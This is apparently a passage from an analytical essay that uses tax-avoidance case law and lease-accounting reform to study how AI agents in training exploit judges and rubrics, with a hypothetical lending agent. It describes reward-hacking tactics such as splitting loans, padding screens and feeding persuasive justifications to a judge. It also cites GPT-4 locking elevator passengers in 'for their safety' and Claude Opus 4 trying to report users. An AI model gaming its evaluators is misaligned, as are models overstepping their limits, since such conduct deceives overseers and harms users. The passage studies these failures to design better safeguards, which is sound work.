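A legislature can find loopholes with the same kind of search that an avoider would use. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype that translates selected tax and company laws into formal rules and then explores what a company could do under them.

Their example is an American company with a patent to use in four countries. It can create subsidiaries, license the patent to them, or transfer ownership of the patent. The program generates many plans from these steps and keeps those in which the company does business in all four countries. These plans earn the same revenue, so large differences in after-tax profit must come from the legal structure. The program ranks the plans by profit, looks for sudden jumps, and checks which legal provisions occur unusually often among the most profitable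 plans.

The top group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law concerning low-tax places such as Bermuda. This exposed the "Dutch sandwich," part of a real arrangement that companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The researchers already knew about the scheme and chose the laws with it in mind, so they have not yet shown that the prototype can find an unknown loophole in a whole tax code.

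SocioHack gives some idea of what a less guided search could find. In its drug-patent system, the first exploit led to a patch much like a 2003 American law. Before that law, brand-name drug makers could repeatedly delay a cheaper rival for 30 months at a time. Later patches matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision on payments to rivals, and then bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Those bills were already public, so the agent may have known the ideas in them.

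The researchers suggest that legislators use such agents to test draft rules, with experts checking every result. A developer could test a draft rubric the same way. The developer would have an advantage over a legislature, because the agent that attacks the draft can be a copy of the one that will later train on it. Zhong and colleagues make the similar point that attackers and agents from the same generation of models tend to find the same exploits.

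### When patching converges

Suppose an attacker can find m flaws in a judge, and each patch creates r new flaws on average, as the 1991 rule on shares did when it left out own-company shares. The expected number of patches is

m + mr + mr² + … = m / (1 − r)

if r is below 1. A judge with 20 flaws needs 25 patches if r is 0.2, and 200 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit.

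Patching therefore works best when a checker starts with few flaws. KernelBench had one short checker, and a patch from one task protected the others. The final checker for one task used fixes from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself. A moral judge that covers lending, medicine and employment is much more like Terminal Bench, with its varied tasks, than KernelBench.

A patch also needs to address the mechanism behind an exploit. The 1998 rule on assets that employees could readily convert into cash covered wine, carpets and any similar asset that came next, so advisers had to turn to more elaborate schemes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar approach with AI agents. Changes to the test environment reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing task success. The most effective changes separated agents more securely from the evaluation and limited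 their access to files, which can block exploits that nobody has listed.

For the lending company, a patch of this kind might require borrowers, before they sign, to state the total they will repay. That would catch confusing loans regardless of the hour they were offered or the number of screens involved. The agent might still learn to coach borrowers through the question, so even this patch could create a new flaw.

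Finally, someone outside the training loop has to check the result. The company can do part of this with its phone interviews if it doesn't use them to retrain the judge or the agent. The interviews would show whether the patch worked or the agent has only changed its method. The company would also need to test the patched judge on good loans, including loans made at 1 a.m. to borrowers who understood the terms and needed the money.

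Patching the judge cannot fix some flaws. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times. In the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result, so no checker can distinguish the two. The lending judge has the same problem whenever a borrower's file looks the same whether or not the borrower understood the loan. The company then has to change what goes into the borrower's file.

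## Reading rules by their purpose

A patch stops the scheme its author had in mind. Courts can respond more generally, without a new rule, by asking what the legislature was trying to achieve with the existing rule and whether it meant the rule to cover the arrangement in front of them. Lawyers call this purposive interpretation. It usually goes together with substance over form, which means treating a transaction according to its real effect rather than its legal form. McBarnet counts substance over form among the "big powers" that regulators need against creative compliance.

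### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company called United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. Gregory wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed them over, their value would have counted as a dividend, with a large tax bill. According to the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Gregory took a longer route:

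- On September 18, Gregory had a new company, Averill, set up in Delaware.
- On September 21, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
- On September 24, Gregory dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares as its only assets, and immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Shareholders owed no tax on shares they received under "a plan of reorganization." The statute defined a reorganization to include a transfer of assets from one company to another, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterward. United had transferred assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's only shareholder, controlled Averill, so the transfer met the definition. Gregory reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88 on the sale. The tax authority wanted to tax the full $133,333.33 as a dividend.

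A tax tribunal sided with Gregory, but an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the appeals court. The Supreme Court asked whether what Gregory did, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended." The justices read "reorganization" as the reorganization of a business. Averill never did any business, and it existed for six days solely to pass the shares along.

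The Court did not hold Gregory's wish to save tax against her. It repeated that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and said it would have disregarded her motive if a real reorganization had taken place.

### Ramsay and Furniss

British courts took longer to adopt this approach. After the Duke of Westminster's victory in 1936, they generally accepted genuine legal documents at face value and looked at each step of a scheme separately. Advisers could therefore sell schemes whose steps were all genuine but together produced only a tax loss.

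The company in the Ramsay case had made a taxable gain and bought one of these schemes to cancel it. The scheme worked as follows, using invented round figures. The taxpayer buys a small company and makes it two loans of £100,000, each at 11 percent interest. The terms let the taxpayer lower the rate on one loan if it raises the rate on the other by the same amount, so it changes the rates to 0 and 22 percent. The 22 percent loan is now worth more, and the taxpayer sells it for £180,000. The small company still has to repay the interest-free loan in full, so its shares lose about £80,000 in value, and the taxpayer sells those too.

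The taxpayer gained £80,000 on a loan and lost £80,000 on shares. But the law exempted gains on ordinary loans and allowed people to deduct losses on shares. So the taxpayer claimed the loss, left out the gain, and was out of pocket only for the fees.

In 1981 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, looked at the steps together and found neither a gain nor a loss. Lord Wilberforce explained that capital gains tax operates in the real world and is not a tax on arithmetic (De Souza, 2004, *Fitting Prelude*).

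Three years later, in Furniss v Dawson, the Lords applied the same approach to a scheme that did not cancel itself out. The Dawson family had agreed to sell shares to a company called Wood Bastow. They first exchanged the shares for shares in a new company, Greenjacket, which postponed the tax. Greenjacket then sold the original shares to Wood Bastow. Greenjacket owned those shares only for a moment, but it kept the money from the sale. In a 2001 ruling reproduced by TaxTMI, the House of Lords summarized the earlier decision as treating the family, for tax purposes, as having sold to Wood Bastow and not to Greenjacket.

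### Delays, business reasons and contingencies

The Lords attached two conditions to their approach in Furniss. The parties had to have planned the steps in advance as a single transaction, and they had to have inserted a step with no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. The approach was meant to look past wording, but advisers could plan around the wording of these conditions. They could give the company in the middle a business reason to exist, such as managing the family's investments. They could also have the client carry out the exchange, wait, and find a buyer later. In Craven v White, in 1988, the Lords let taxpayers keep the benefit because the taxpayers had not settled the final sale when they made the exchange.

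Taxpayers also responded by adding a contingency, a small chance that the plan would not go through. They could then argue that the steps were not one transaction, because the last step might not happen. The insurer Scottish Provident tried this with two options on the same British government bonds. One gave a bank the right to buy bonds from the insurer, and the other gave the insurer the right to buy them back. If both sides exercised their options, the trades would cancel out, but the insurer could still claim a tax loss on one trade.

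Taxation (2004), a British trade magazine, explains that the two options would not be exercised together if the bond price fell below 90. The insurer argued that this was unlikely but possible. The Lords found that the parties had chosen 90 to create that possibility. Because the possibility had no commercial justification and was part of the scheme, the Lords treated the options as one transaction that produced no real loss.

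On the same day, November 25, 2004, the House of Lords decided for the taxpayer in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson*. A leasing company in the Barclays group had bought a gas pipeline under the Irish Sea from an Irish state company for about £91 million and leased it back for more than 31 years. The company claimed the tax allowance that businesses get for buying equipment. The tax authority objected that most of the money had gone around in a circle, because the seller had to leave it on deposit as security for the rent.

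To get the allowance, the buyer had to spend money on equipment for its trade and own the equipment as a result. *Please, Re-Lease Me …!* (Miller, 2004) reports that the leasing company finally showed that it had incurred the expense. Parliament wanted to give the allowance to whoever bore the cost of the equipment, regardless of what the seller did with the money, so the tax authority could not win simply by pointing to an artificial step.

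British courts now often use a test from a 2003 Hong Kong case, quoted in *Spirit of the law* (Dodwell, 2015). They ask whether the statute, read according to its purpose, was meant to apply to the transaction, "viewed realistically." The test has no separate conditions about planning or commercial purpose for an adviser to satisfy.

The approach also applies beyond taxes on income and gains. In England, owners of empty commercial buildings have to pay a local property tax called business rates. Avoiders used the definition of the owner as the person entitled to possession, given in UKSC Blog's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and Ors v Rossendale Borough Council and Anor* (2021). According to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities win £10m+ Supreme Court battle over business rates*, companies granted short leases on their empty buildings to shell companies, which then became the "owners."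 The shell companies had no money to pay the tax and soon went into liquidation or ceased to exist. The dispute represented 55 similar cases, with unpaid bills ranging from a few thousand pounds to millions.

The Supreme Court asked why Parliament charges rates on empty buildings. One reason is to encourage owners to bring them back into use, which a shell company with no control over a building cannot do. The justices therefore looked for whoever had a real and practical entitlement to possession, which was still the original company. In December 2025, the Court of Appeal considered how far that ruling extends in *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court*. Casemine's *Commentary on Emeraldshaw Ltd* reports that the court applied the test to the meaning of "owner" generally, not only to the shell-company schemes.

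### The American economic substance test

American courts built on Gregory to develop the economic substance doctrine. Under this doctrine, a transaction can follow the wording of the tax code and still bring no tax benefit if it has no real effect or purpose apart from tax. For years, some appeals courts required both a real economic effect and a business purpose, while others accepted either one.

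In 2010 Congress chose the stricter version and put it in section 7701(o) of the tax code. As the US Tax Court's *Patel v. Commr* sets out, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

1. Apart from federal income tax, it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way.
2. Apart from federal income tax, the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it.

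The test applies only to transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant." Congress did not define the word but told courts to decide relevance as they would have before the statute. Courts now disagree about what this means.

In Patel (November 2025), business owners had set up small insurance companies to insure their own businesses, so that the businesses could deduct the premiums. The Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question to be decided before the two-part test. It decided relevance by looking at how earlier courts had treated similar insurance arrangements, and it found ample evidence that these arrangements lacked economic substance. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a legal blog, reports that the court has since ruled against a similar insurance scheme, in a case where it had postponed the economic substance questions until after Patel.

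*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), a decision by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, takes a broader view of relevance. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, wanted to sell its interest in a Belgian company to its British parent. Its advisers had found a gap in a 2017 tax law that let certain foreign earnings escape American tax if the foreign company had no American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. The group used three internal steps to create $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, then made the sale as the fourth step. Because of the paper earnings, it could treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deduct all of it.

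The plan, called Project Soy, went through 16 versions, and the group carried out the final one over four days in December 2018. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps failed both parts of the test. It argued that the test did not apply, because the plan followed the wording of the code and used ordinary steps, such as changing a subsidiary's legal form.

Two of the three judges disagreed. They found the doctrine relevant when taxpayers mechanically use the code to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. They also judged Project Soy as a whole, reasoning that advisers would otherwise quickly learn to protect complex schemes by including a few ordinary steps. On August 17, 2026, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three of its 12 judges voting to rehear it (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026).

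### Objections to reading by purpose

Judge Allison Eid dissented in Liberty Global on textualist grounds. Textualists hold that courts should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words and not look for an intention behind them. In a speech, Sales (2025) traces the American shift toward this view to the 1980s.

Eid argued that the majority's reading made the word "relevant" redundant and gave the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. On Eid's reading, courts may examine economic reality only when the words of the specific provision refer to it, as "reorganization" did in Gregory and "loss" does. But when Congress lets a company choose its legal form, the company may choose for tax reasons alone. Eid would therefore have checked each step of Project Soy against the provision that governed it.

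This objection matters for moral judges because some rules work better without appeal to purpose. Suppose the lending company requires a 24-hour wait before any loan above $1,000. If the judge may set the rule aside when its purpose seems satisfied, the agent can argue that this borrower has already thought it over. A developer could avoid this by requiring a plan to satisfy both the rule's wording and its purpose, though some harmless plans would then fail on a technicality. Dodwell describes a British case, Lobler, in which a man accidentally triggered a huge tax charge by cashing in an investment the wrong way. The tax authority insisted on collecting the tax until a tribunal found a way to grant relief.

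Other critics object that taxpayers cannot plan around a purpose that judges will identify later. Lord Hoffmann, whom Dodwell quotes, wrote that Parliament can express an intention to tax only through a statute, and that any other approach leads into "dangerous and unpredictable territory." Dodwell adds that judges sometimes cannot work out what a provision was for, and that business practices can develop in ways no legislator considered. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* compares the government's position to "I know it when I see it." The US Chamber of Commerce's *Patel v. IRS* (2025) describes the Chamber's brief urging the Tax Court to keep the doctrine predictable.

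Unfairness to an agent matters less than unfairness to a taxpayer, but inconsistency is a problem. If a judge's view of a plan's purpose varies from one reading to the next, an agent that can resubmit a bad plan will eventually get it approved.

### AI constitutions and statutory construction

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) study this inconsistency. They point out that legal systems have ways to limit disagreement about what a law means. Agencies turn vague statutes into specific regulations, judges follow precedent and accepted methods of interpretation, higher courts correct them, and legislatures leave a record of their debates. The standard method for training a model on a constitution has none of this. A model might read "minimize harm" as covering only physical harm in one case and emotional harm in the next,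 and the agent then trains on both verdicts.

He et al. borrow two of these legal methods. One revises ambiguous rules until interpreters disagree less about them, as an agency might. The other puts instructions for interpreting rules in the judge's prompt. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using a panel of models as interpreters. Both methods made the panel significantly more consistent.

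They measured disagreement with entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly. If 10 interpreters split five to five on whether a response complies with a rule, the entropy is 1 bit. If they split nine to one, it is 0.47 bits, and if they all agree, it is 0, even when they all make the same mistake. For example, ten models that treat a signature as proof of understanding would agree about the lending agent's 1 a.m. loans. Consistency removes the benefit of resubmitting the same plan, but it does not stop an agent from finding plans that the whole panel misjudges.

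A judge can take a rule's purpose too far. In the same work, the researchers asked GPT-4, an older model, to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting humans come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the elevator for their own safety. It released them only after the researchers told it that some time had passed.

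GPT-4 was following the broad purpose of protecting people, with no limit on how far it should go. In Hurstwood, the justices asked the narrower question of why Parliament charges rates on empty buildings. A constitution would probably guide a judge better by giving a reason for each rule than by giving only a general aim. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude already includes reasons. A paper by He and colleagues suggests that vague principles may have contributed to an episode in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities, which Anthropic had not explicitly told it to do.

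### The lending judge with a purpose

Suppose the lending company rewrites its judge's instructions. Under the old version, the judge checked whether the borrower had received and signed the terms. The new version adds the purpose of that check, which is to ensure that borrowers know what they will have to repay and can refuse. The judge must now also view the arrangement realistically and reject a loan that meets the wording but defeats the purpose.

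A judge that applied these instructions well would stop many of the agent's tricks. Fourteen screens that a tired borrower scrolls through in forty seconds do not inform the borrower, just as Averill did not reorganize a business. The agent might add a right to cancel that expires at 1:30 a.m. This looks like protection, but hardly anyone would use it, and the judge could disregard it as the Lords disregarded the contingency in Scottish Provident.

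The company could also borrow from the American test by having the judge check whether each feature of an offer changes anything for the borrower apart from making approval more likely. The company can sometimes find this out by experiment. If borrowers who see fourteen screens understand their loans no better than borrowers who see two, the other twelve serve only to win the judge's approval. The second half of the test, about purpose, is harder to apply to an agent, which may have no motive that anyone can identify.

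Judging the whole plan matters most when the agent can split it into parts. Suppose a borrower takes a $300 loan with a $45 fee, due in two weeks. When the borrower cannot repay the $300, the agent collects the fee and offers another loan on the same terms. After eight loans, the borrower has paid $360 in fees to borrow $300. Each file correctly discloses a $45 fee, and each loan might deserve approval by itself, but a judge that receives one file at a time has no record of the $360 total.

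The judge therefore needs to see the borrower's history and the loans the agent expects to offer next. The company also has to decide how far back and ahead the judge looks. If the judge reviews 90 days of loans, the agent can gain by spreading the fees over a longer period, much as taxpayers after Furniss put time between the exchange and the sale. If a rule links loans only when the agent planned them together, the agent can avoid it by leaving later loans unplanned, as taxpayers could with later steps after Craven v White. It would be safer to link all loans made to the same borrower, planned or not, although loans through a partner company could still escape the rule.

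Viewing everything together also makes the file longer, which leaves more room for misleading description if the agent writes it. The judge may have seen few complete histories in training, so it could make larger errors on them than on single loans.

### When the agent can search the judge's idea of purpose

A court takes a law's purpose from sources that the taxpayer cannot alter, such as the rest of the statute, the legislature's reports and the problem the legislature was trying to solve. Liberty Global could revise Project Soy 16 times, but no revision changed what Congress had intended in 2017. The company also could not test all 16 versions on the judges and use the one they liked best.

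The agent cannot edit the lending company's written reason either. But the verdict depends on the judge's estimate of whether a plan serves that reason, which the judge learned to make from examples, just as it learned to recognize consent. Its errors here may be smaller than its errors about consent, and they will affect different plans, but a search for high scores will still select plans that the judge overrates.

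Human judges also learn their sense of what a rule is for, and good advocates sometimes mislead them. But an advocate does not get the thousands of attempts that an agent in training gets.

How much a purpose check helps therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose the old judge wrongly approves one plan in 10,000, and the purpose check catches 99 percent of those, so that one bad plan in a million passes both. In a training run of 128,000 random tries, the old judge alone is almost certain to approve at least one bad plan. Adding the purpose check lowers the chance to 12 percent, but over 10 such runs it rises to 72 percent. Training also usually finds flaws faster than random tries do. The 99 percent is optimistic if the same model does both checks, because it is likely to misjudge the purpose of the same plans it misjudges on consent. In SocioHack, for example, when the agent's own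 model reviewed the agent's exploits, it missed most of them.

Asking about purpose can create a new weakness, because it gives the agent something to argue about. The agent could write that it divided the terms into fourteen screens so that borrowers could consider each cost separately. Some honest lenders might give the same reason. Much cruder justifications changed Delphi's verdicts. Current models are harder to fool, but an agent would try more than one justification.

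The company can reduce this risk by keeping the agent's explanations out of the judge's file and including facts from other sources instead. It can use a well-chosen purpose to decide which facts to collect. If disclosure is meant to ensure that borrowers know what they will repay, someone can ask them how much they expect to repay. A borrower who expects to repay $345 but will probably pay $660 has not understood the arrangement, however well the agent explains its fourteen screens.

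## Replacing detailed rules with broad principles

A court that reads a detailed rule by its purpose still works from the rule. Rule-makers can go further and drop most of the detail, so that the purpose itself becomes the law. Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule, because the driver's speed alone settles whether the driver broke it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" would be a standard, because someone has to decide afterward what was reasonable. Accountants use "standard" for any official set of requirements and call broad ones "principles-based".

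Slaw's *Standards, Rules, and Law's Quest for Certainty* (2021) cites John Braithwaite's view that rules work better when the conduct is simple and stable and no huge economic interests are at stake. Corporate borrowing meets none of these conditions. Accounting is a useful test because rule-makers have tried both detailed rules and broad principles on the same transactions.

### The 90 percent lease

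Suppose a company needs a machine that costs $1 million and will last ten years. If it borrows the money, the debt appears on its balance sheet. It can also lease the machine. Under the old American standard, a company had to record a lease as a debt if the lease lasted at least 75 percent of the machine's life, or if the payments had a present value of at least 90 percent of the machine's price. (Present value is what future payments are worth today, after discounting for interest. Other tests covered leases that let the company keep the machine.)

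A seven-year lease covers 70 percent of the machine's life, so it does not trigger the first test. At an interest rate of 6 percent, seven annual payments of $161,300 have a present value of about $900,400, and the company must record the debt. If each payment is $159,500, the present value is about $890,400, or 89 percent of the price, and the company records no debt. If the company has $1 million of equity and $1 million of other debt, cutting each payment by $1,800 lowers its reported ratio of debt to equity from 1.9 to 1.0.

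The company may not even need the lower payment, because the interest rate is partly an estimate, and at 6.4 percent the original payments are worth only about $887,800.

IFAC, the international accountants' federation, reports that some companies took great pains to keep leases off their balance sheets. Some retail chains that failed during the financial crisis had hidden lease commitments up to 66 times their reported debt. By 2016, according to IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016), listed companies using international or American standards had almost $3 trillion of lease commitments off their balance sheets. (The IASB, or International Accounting Standards Board, writes the international standards.)

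In a 2003 study for Congress, staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, rejected the argument that percentage tests make companies easier to compare. They called this comparability illusory, because the tests treat nearly identical transactions very differently when they fall just on either side of the line. The staff also rejected principles without guidance, which give accountants too little help in applying them. They recommended standards that state their objective, give enough detail to apply it, and avoid exceptions and percentage tests.

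### What the new lease standards changed

The IASB and its American counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, issued new lease standards in 2016. Under the IASB's standard, IFRS 16, a company records nearly every lease as an asset and a debt. A leased machine goes on the balance sheet whether the payments are worth 89 or 90 percent of its price. The main exemptions cover leases of 12 months or less and low-value items such as personal computers.

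IFRS 16 made the greater difference by removing the distinction that companies had been exploiting, not simply by moving from rules to principles. The previous international standard already used the broad test of whether a lease was economically similar to buying the asset, and most leases still stayed off the balance sheet.

The new American standard also puts most leases on the balance sheet, but it kept two categories of lease. According to BDO's *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842*, the category now affects how a company spreads the expense over time. The standard replaced the old percentages with phrases, such as whether a lease covers a "major part" of the asset's life or its payments amount to "substantially all" of the asset's value. But under the accompanying guidance, companies can reasonably read these phrases as 75 percent and 90 percent. Deloitte's *Appendix H — Roadmap Updates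 for 2025* lists a new passage on using such bright lines. Companies can therefore still apply the old thresholds, but they can no longer use them to keep a lease's debt off the balance sheet.

Companies have adapted to the new standards too. The IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2025), which relies mostly on American evidence for this point, reports that companies altered contracts, bought some assets instead of leasing them, and used more short-term leases and variable payments. Variable payments, such as shop rent that depends on sales, generally stay off the balance sheet. In one study in the review, they rose from 24 percent of operating lease expenses in 2020 to 26.5 percent in 2022 among companies that reported them. The rise is small, and recovering sales after the pandemic may explain some of it.

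On balance, the reform seems to have worked. The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* reports that all 12 board members concluded in July 2026 that IFRS 16 was working as intended overall, though some of its running costs were higher than expected. Accounting Today's *FASB admits leases standard was costlier than expected* reports a similar verdict on the American standard. The leasing industry's EL&F magazine writes that off-balance-sheet structuring "has largely disappeared."

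### FRS 5 and the true-and-fair override

Britain came closer to trying a pure principle. Its Accounting Standards Board wanted a standard, FRS 5, that would simply tell companies to report the substance of their transactions. According to McBarnet, FRS 5 took nine years and four drafts, because critics kept objecting that the principle was vague, uncertain and impractical. Companies and their advisers asked how the standard would apply to particular deals, and the board added detailed examples. Some readers then treated the examples as new rules.

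*Accounting standards, implementation guidance, and example-based reasoning* (Clor-Proell and Nelson, 2007) draws on psychology research to predict that accountants will tend to conclude that their own case qualifies for the same treatment as a standard's example. An adviser can exploit this tendency by copying the example's visible features into a deal with a different effect.

British law also had a broader principle, which required accounts to give "a true and fair view." If following a specific rule would prevent that, directors had to depart from the rule. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began work in 1991, could ask a court to make directors personally pay for correcting their accounts. The panel announced that it would act against accounts that were not true and fair, even if a company could argue that they complied with the standards.

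By 2001 the panel had never used the override against creative compliance. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company, and had taken no case to court. The panel did examine companies that had themselves invoked the override to depart from a rule, and it tended to make them follow the rule. McBarnet warns that this may have set a precedent for putting rules ahead of the principle.

The panel had reasons to be careful. Its chairman called its powers "draconian," and an accounting regulator told McBarnet and Whelan that "a daft judge can kill a standard." Some companies also argued that they satisfied the override by giving the true picture in the notes to their accounts while following the letter of the rules in the main figures. But banks and analysts calculate debt ratios from the main figures.

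British accounting has since changed its standards but kept both principles. Listed groups moved to international standards in 2005, and a new standard, FRS 102, replaced FRS 5 for most other companies in 2015. FRS 102 also requires companies to report the substance of transactions, yet many of their leases stayed off the balance sheet until a specific amendment took effect in 2026. The international standards have a similar override, which is meant to stop companies from using compliance with the rules to mislead, but can also let them avoid the rules. In its best-known use, the French bank Société Générale invoked it to include losses from January 2008, when the bank closed a rogue trader's positions, in its accounts for 2007.

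### What accountants and auditors do

*Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews studies of whether vague or precise standards restrain people better, including two experiments by Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995). In these experiments, tax practitioners decided how to report a client's doubtful position under either a vague verbal threshold or a stricter numerical one. Practitioners given the verbal threshold interpreted its wording in the client's favor. Those given the number couldn't do that, so they judged the evidence for the client's position more generously, and their decisions were just as aggressive.

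The same thing can happen with a lease. Even if the standard fixes the threshold at 90 percent, the company has some freedom in estimating the interest rate.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm to recall clients who had tried to manipulate their reported earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts. The researchers called an attempt structured if the client had changed a real contract, transaction or activity, or its timing, instead of just making a favorable estimate. The table shows how often the auditors made the client correct the accounts:

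| Accounting standard | Unstructured attempts corrected | Structured attempts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Precise | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |

Precise standards helped auditors stop clients who had not planned around them, because the auditor could point to the rule. But they helped clients who had structured the transaction to comply. They also seem to have encouraged structuring, since 23 percent of attempts under precise standards were structured, compared with 7 percent under imprecise ones. However, there were only 67 structured attempts, and the data depend on the auditors' memories.

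An agent in training is like the clients who structure their transactions, because it keeps adjusting its plans until they pass. How well precise rules work overall against unstructured attempts would therefore be a poor guide to how well a precise judge will work against the agent.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. Lim and Cheng (2016), in *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*, describe the sample as nearly 100 American executives deciding how to report hypothetical leases. The officers reported less aggressively, and agreed with one another more, when the standard was less precise. A strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, made them less aggressive only when the standard was precise. Real accounts showed a similar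 pattern. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins, 2012) compared large companies' leases from 2007 to 2009, and Lim and Cheng report that companies using the American percentages were more likely to keep leases off their balance sheets.

Evidence from outside leasing is mixed. Lim and Cheng cite a comparison in which companies from 20 countries that adopted the more principles-based international standards in 2005 showed more signs of aggressive reporting than companies elsewhere. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* found that the effect of precise standards also depended on incentives. Precise standards led people with short-term incentives to report higher income, but people with long-term incentives to report lower current income.

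The executives in the lease experiments were cautious under the vague standard because they worried that regulators or courts would second-guess them. Nelson's review concludes that imprecise standards work best with vigorous enforcement. A rejected plan has few consequences for an agent in training, so the main reason principles restrained these executives is missing unless developers find a substitute.

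### Rubrics and general principles for AI judges

AI developers face the same choice when they write a judge's instructions. They can give the judge a detailed rubric or a general principle such as "approve the loan only if the borrower understands what they will repay."

Rubrics have a statistical advantage. Suppose each criterion's score contains an independent random error with the same variance. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the error in the total is then that variance divided by

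M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With five equally weighted criteria, M is 5, so an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each criterion shrinks to about 0.09 in the total. If one criterion has a weight of 6 and the other four have a weight of 1, M is 2.5 and the error is about 0.13. The errors don't shrink this way if they have a common cause. A judge that treats a signature as proof of understanding may make that mistake on all five criteria.

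Detailed rules may also reduce bias. According to a summary from Palo Alto University, Erik Girvan argues in a 2016 article that learning legal rules reduces the effect of stereotypes on legal decisions, while learning broad standards does not. This may not carry over to language models, but emotional wording and point of view do affect their moral verdicts, and narrow questions might reduce those effects.

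General principles can work well. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained models using feedback based on roughly one instruction to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized from it, and their responses expressed no interest in goals such as power. More detailed principles still gave better control over specific harms.

Gunjal and colleagues found in 2025 that training on rubric scores improved results on HealthBench by up to about 30 percent compared with training on a judge's single overall rating. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it may favor agents trained on them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the rubric-trained model's medical answers looked better only when the panel had the rubric.

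A rubric can also make exploitation easier to learn. Bhattarai and colleagues value rubrics because they give partial credit, so an answer that meets one of three criteria earns more than one that meets none. An agent that fools the judge on one criterion also gets partial credit, so it can learn to fool the judge one criterion at a time.

A single principle avoids this problem only by giving all agents less guidance, including honest ones. It also makes the judge less consistent. The remedies that He and colleagues tested, clearer rules and instructions for interpreting them, both add detail, as the examples in FRS 5 did.

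None of these experiments made the main comparison, between an agent trained on a moral rubric and one trained on a moral principle. The lending company could do so by training two copies of its agent for the same number of steps with the same judge model, instructed to apply the rubric to one copy and the principle to the other. It could then use borrower interviews to compare the loans.

Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes a theoretical model in which principles work better than rules when auditors have strong evidence, but worse when the evidence is weak and managers could manipulate it. By that reasoning, the company should be wary of giving its judge a broad principle while the agent still writes the file. It could rely on the principle more if the file included an independent interview with the borrower.

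### How training turns a principle into fixed features

In accounting, principles turn into rules because people ask for guidance. *Principles Based Standards in Accounting* (2013) argues that attempts to apply a principle can end in a list of attributes, which then become criteria much like rules. Something similar happens when developers write rubrics. Bhattarai and colleagues had a language model use scientific documents to write criteria for good answers, then added expected terms and other cues so that different judges would agree more often. Their agent improved on unrelated tests, so the cues evidently did not ruin the training. But an agent can insert an expected term without understanding it.

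Training can produce the same result even if nobody writes any guidance. A judge with a general principle must still base its score on what is in the file. Suppose the lending judge must decide whether borrowers understand their loans, and it gives higher scores when the file shows that the borrower asked a question. This is sensible because people who ask questions often understand more. The agent then adds a button labeled "What will I repay?" and prompts every borrower to press it. The files now show a question and an answer, and the scores rise, although most borrowers pressed the button only to reach the next screen.

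The agent can do this without reading the principle, because it learns from the scores. The features that the judge rewards serve as its rule. The company's pass mark of 0.9 works like the old lease test, because a loan that scores 0.89 fails and a slightly altered version passes.

Lyu and colleagues' results with math judges support this account. The judges only had to decide whether an answer was right, yet agents still found particular kinds of bad answer that the judges accepted.

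A learned rule of this kind is harder to find than a written one. Anyone could read the 90 percent test and see how to get around it, and the SEC could criticize it. The rule about borrowers' questions exists only in the judge's behavior, so the company could keep rereading its one-sentence principle without noticing the problem. The company can test for it by removing the borrower's question from a file and seeing how far the score falls.

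The lease reforms also suggest a remedy that depends less on wording. If the company interviews borrowers only before approving loans above $1,000, the agent can avoid the interview by offering $990. Replacing "$1,000" with "a substantial amount" would make the limit less obvious, but the agent would learn from experience roughly where it lies. If the company interviews every borrower before lending, as IFRS 16 puts nearly every lease on the balance sheet, the agent gains nothing by changing the loan's size. Interviewing everyone would cost more, and any exemption for very small loans would give the agent a reason to make more of those loans.

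## General anti-abuse rules

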